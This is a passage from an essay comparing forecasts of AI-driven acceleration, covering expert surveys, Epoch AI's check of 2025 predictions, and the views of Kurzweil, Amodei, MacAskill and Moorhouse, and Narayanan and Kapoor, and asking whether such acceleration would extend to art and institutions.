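In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the question closest to the singularity was whether AI that does nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of 299 respondents, 29% thought this likely, 24% gave it about even odds and 47% thought it unlikely. Another group gave a median chance of 20% that progress would speed up dramatically within two years of machines being able to do every task, and 80% within thirty years, the same as in 2016. Many researchers therefore seem to expect something like More's Surge. However, they were forecasting technology,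 and the question did not mention art or institutions.

### Newer panels

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a panel of more than 300 experts who answer new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year over 15 years, and the event happened in the second year. One surprise doesn't prove that the panel was badly wrong, but it fits a pattern, since actual results also overtook the median expert's forecast for a coding benchmark soon after the fourth round closed (Forecasting Research Institute, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*).

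The panel also considered three scenarios for 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer. *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, stated that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance. The institute corrected its report after a reader objected that the experts had instead estimated what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the closest to reality.

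An average answer of 23% can come from different beliefs. Every expert might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, in which case none of them expects a clear case of rapid progress. Or every expert might see a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose it.

The scenario is also flawed for judging how far a singularity would reach, because it groups great novels with fast science and so assumes that art and technology will advance at the same time. An expert who expected cures for cancer but no great novels would have had no scenario that fitted.

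### Forecasting benchmarks and forecasting people

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* checks the forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Most had worked in or studied AI, and half of the group expected machines to be able to do every task by 2030.

| What they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
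| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

Their forecasts were mostly good for benchmarks but worse for people's behaviour. Compared with the forecasts, customers spent almost twice as much on AI, and the public worried about it less than a third as much.

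Change in institutions and the arts is hard to forecast, partly because data are lacking. Forecasters can extrapolate from a model's past test scores, but no comparable record exists of how quickly hospitals reorganise or composers adopt a new style. AI experts also have no special knowledge of hospitals or composers. And institutions often change because of events unrelated to the technology. For example, a forecaster in 2019 would have had to predict the COVID-19 pandemic to foresee how quickly American telemedicine would grow.

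Forecasts can also change what happens. A legislature that expects AI to take over hiring may pass a law against it, which would make the forecast wrong.

In Epoch AI's comparison, people who expected machines to do every task by 2030 forecast 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. Accuracy over one year therefore doesn't settle who is right about the long run, and the arguments behind a long-range forecast usually deserve more attention than its date.

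### Kurzweil's faster brains

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil still predicts human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045, as he has for decades. His dates for technology have held up better than the dates most AI researchers gave in 2023.

He thinks the human brain is the slow step, and that connecting it to computers would solve the problem. He expects that during the 2030s, tiny devices in the brain will link people's thinking to extra computing power in the cloud. People, including those who run institutions, would then speed up along with their machines. He also expects new kinds of art, in which an audience could experience a character's unspoken thoughts directly. If he is right, it follows almost automatically that a singularity would extend to art, management and social life, because slow human thinking would no longer limit them.

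Kurzweil's plan to speed people up with brain devices would have to pass through the institutions it is supposed to speed up. Regulators would want long trials before healthy people put devices in their brains, and many people would refuse. Kurzweil told More in 2002 that progress flows around such obstacles, as it did when researchers avoided the dispute over embryos. But this plan can't avoid people's objections in the same way, because it needs their consent.

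### Amodei's limits on intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is more specific about what intelligence can't do. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes the central idea of his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), which is to ask how much extra intelligence helps with a task when something else is scarce. Amodei compares this to an air force, which needs both planes and pilots and gains little from more pilots once it runs out of planes.

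He lists five things that could limit the acceleration. Cells, animals and people take time to respond, however clever the experimenter is. Sometimes the necessary data do not exist, as in particle physics, where learning more may require a bigger accelerator. Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict much better. Human laws, habits and fears limit what an AI may do. Finally, nothing can break the laws of physics. He expects all but the last of these limits to loosen, because "over time intelligence itself increasingly routes around the other factors".

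Amodei is most optimistic about biology, where he expects 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. Suppose a new drug now takes ten years to develop, with two years spent on thinking and eight on experiments and trials. If the thinking took no time, the drug would still take eight years. To develop it ten times faster, researchers would also have to cut the experiments and trials to one year.

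Amodei answers that trials take so long partly because most drugs work only slightly. As a rule, a drug with ten times the effect needs about a hundredth as many patients to demonstrate it. This is a good argument about efficacy but a weaker one about safety, since a one-year trial can't reveal harm that appears after five years.

He is much less sure about governments, and sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace by itself. For developing countries, he describes a hopeful scenario in which economies grow by 20% a year, half of it from better economic decisions made with AI. That half depends on finance ministries following good advice, which had uneven results for the Kenyan business owners.

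A commenter in the discussion *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace* doubts that anyone can be confident that most of the bottlenecks on the list cannot be sped up or avoided. The opposite objection is that even a tenfold acceleration in biology assumes researchers will soon find many ways to do this. Both objections are hard to test before AI has worked on the problem for several years.

Amodei's five limits have little to do with writing a poem. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his later essay on AI's risks, describes "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, including writing. He therefore assumes from the start that such AI can make good art. His limits would still apply to audiences, who need time to hear new music and decide whether they like it.

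In a passage quoted by Lockwood, that essay also estimates that AI is perhaps one or two years from building its own successor without human help. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes an even broader prediction by Amodei that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. In December 2026, with a year left in that forecast, it looked right for many kinds of mathematics but doubtful for open-ended work, where the best models had still failed to meet Epoch AI's standard on any task.

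### MacAskill and Moorhouse's century in a decade

The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse find a greater acceleration plausible and worry about its effect on institutions. In "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" (2025), they argue that once AI can do research, total research could grow far faster than the number of human scientists ever has. This could produce a century of technological progress in a decade, even if new ideas keep getting harder to find.

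They ask readers to imagine the events of the last hundred years happening in ten, while people think and deliberate as slowly as before. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasted 13 days, so at ten times the pace Kennedy and Khrushchev would have had about 31 hours. A government elected for four years would face forty years' worth of new technology before the next election.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could help institutions keep up with rapid acceleration, for example by improving forecasts and advice or helping governments negotiate. But they want governments to prepare in advance, because some decisions would have to be made before that help was good enough or before officials trusted it.

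One objection is that governments rarely fail because they lack advice, as the long delays over workers' compensation and telemedicine showed. MacAskill and Moorhouse could reply that AI might also help opposing groups find a deal both prefer, though nobody has shown this on a national scale.

A different objection follows from More's view that the slower parts of society hold back the faster ones. Institutions that can't keep up with a technology may slow it down instead of being overwhelmed by it. The scenario in which technology overwhelms institutions is most plausible for technologies that a company or an army can develop without outside approval, such as software or weapons.

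The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 experts in 2026, and most thought AI governance was failing. One of their main fears was regulatory capture, in which AI companies gain power over the governments meant to oversee them. A captured government could act quickly and still fail to oversee the companies, because it would be acting for them.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect organisations to limit the acceleration. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) still treats AI as important. Thompson (2026) explains in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that they place it alongside electricity, the car and the internet.

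Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a company then has to build something dependable with it, and customers have to change how they work, which may take decades. Poor reliability causes much of the delay. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) at Harvard describes work in which Kapoor, Narayanan and others propose measuring reliability separately from accuracy, because it has lagged behind. An AI that orders a shop's stock correctly on 99% of days has less than a 3% chance of getting through a year without a mistake. The shop's owner can tolerate that if a bad order only means a few spare napkins, but a hospital pharmacy can't tolerate the same error rate.

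Kapoor and Narayanan updated their position with Rishi Bommasani in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026). The three call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the idea that AI will automate AI research. They still think that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient.

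Of the four positions, this one is closest to the narrow claim, although it predicts that organisations will eventually change a great deal. It also best fits the evidence from firms, most of which had gained little from AI by early 2026.

The best objection is that competition could force faster change. A commenter on *High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor* imagines a firm that automates every job except the chief executive's. The chief executive then slows the whole firm, and a rival that automates that job too could drive it out of business. Like Kurzweil's similar reply to More, this argument is stronger for businesses than for courts or schools.

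oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that the most serious risks don't depend on adoption. A single group that used AI to make a biological weapon could do enormous harm while most hospitals still kept their old software. The blogger concedes, however, that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to being right about the labour market by 2035.

The same critique identifies a prediction by Narayanan and Kapoor that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events. In spring 2025, a team of professional forecasters led a team of the best AI systems by 20 points per question. For questions from May to August 2026, the lead was 0.26 points, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's "FutureEval Summer 2026 Results" (December 2026). The prediction has narrowly held so far, but later results may refute it.

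### What would count against each position

The last column below is an inference from each argument, since the authors have mostly not named such tests themselves.

| Position | What limits the acceleration | Can AI remove the limit? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | The speed and capacity of the human brain | Yes, by extending the brain | Hardly any healthy people use brain devices to think faster by 2040 |
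| Amodei | The physical world, missing data, complexity, people and the laws of physics | Mostly, given time, except for the laws of physics | AI surpasses biologists, but ten years later new treatments arrive no faster |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Institutions that decide too slowly | Partly, if they adopt AI in time | AI does most research for several years, but technology advances at its old pace |
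| Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan | Human and organisational change | Not quickly | Large, long-established organisations rebuild their work around AI within two or three years and become far more productive |

These positions overlap more than the arguments between their supporters suggest. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) sets out what Kapoor and several colleagues agree on with the creators of AI 2027, a scenario in which AI soon automates its own development. Both sides thought that AI might still fail at some routine tasks in 2029 and that its economic effect would be at least comparable to the internet's. If AI is about as important as the internet by then, that would be consistent with both positions.
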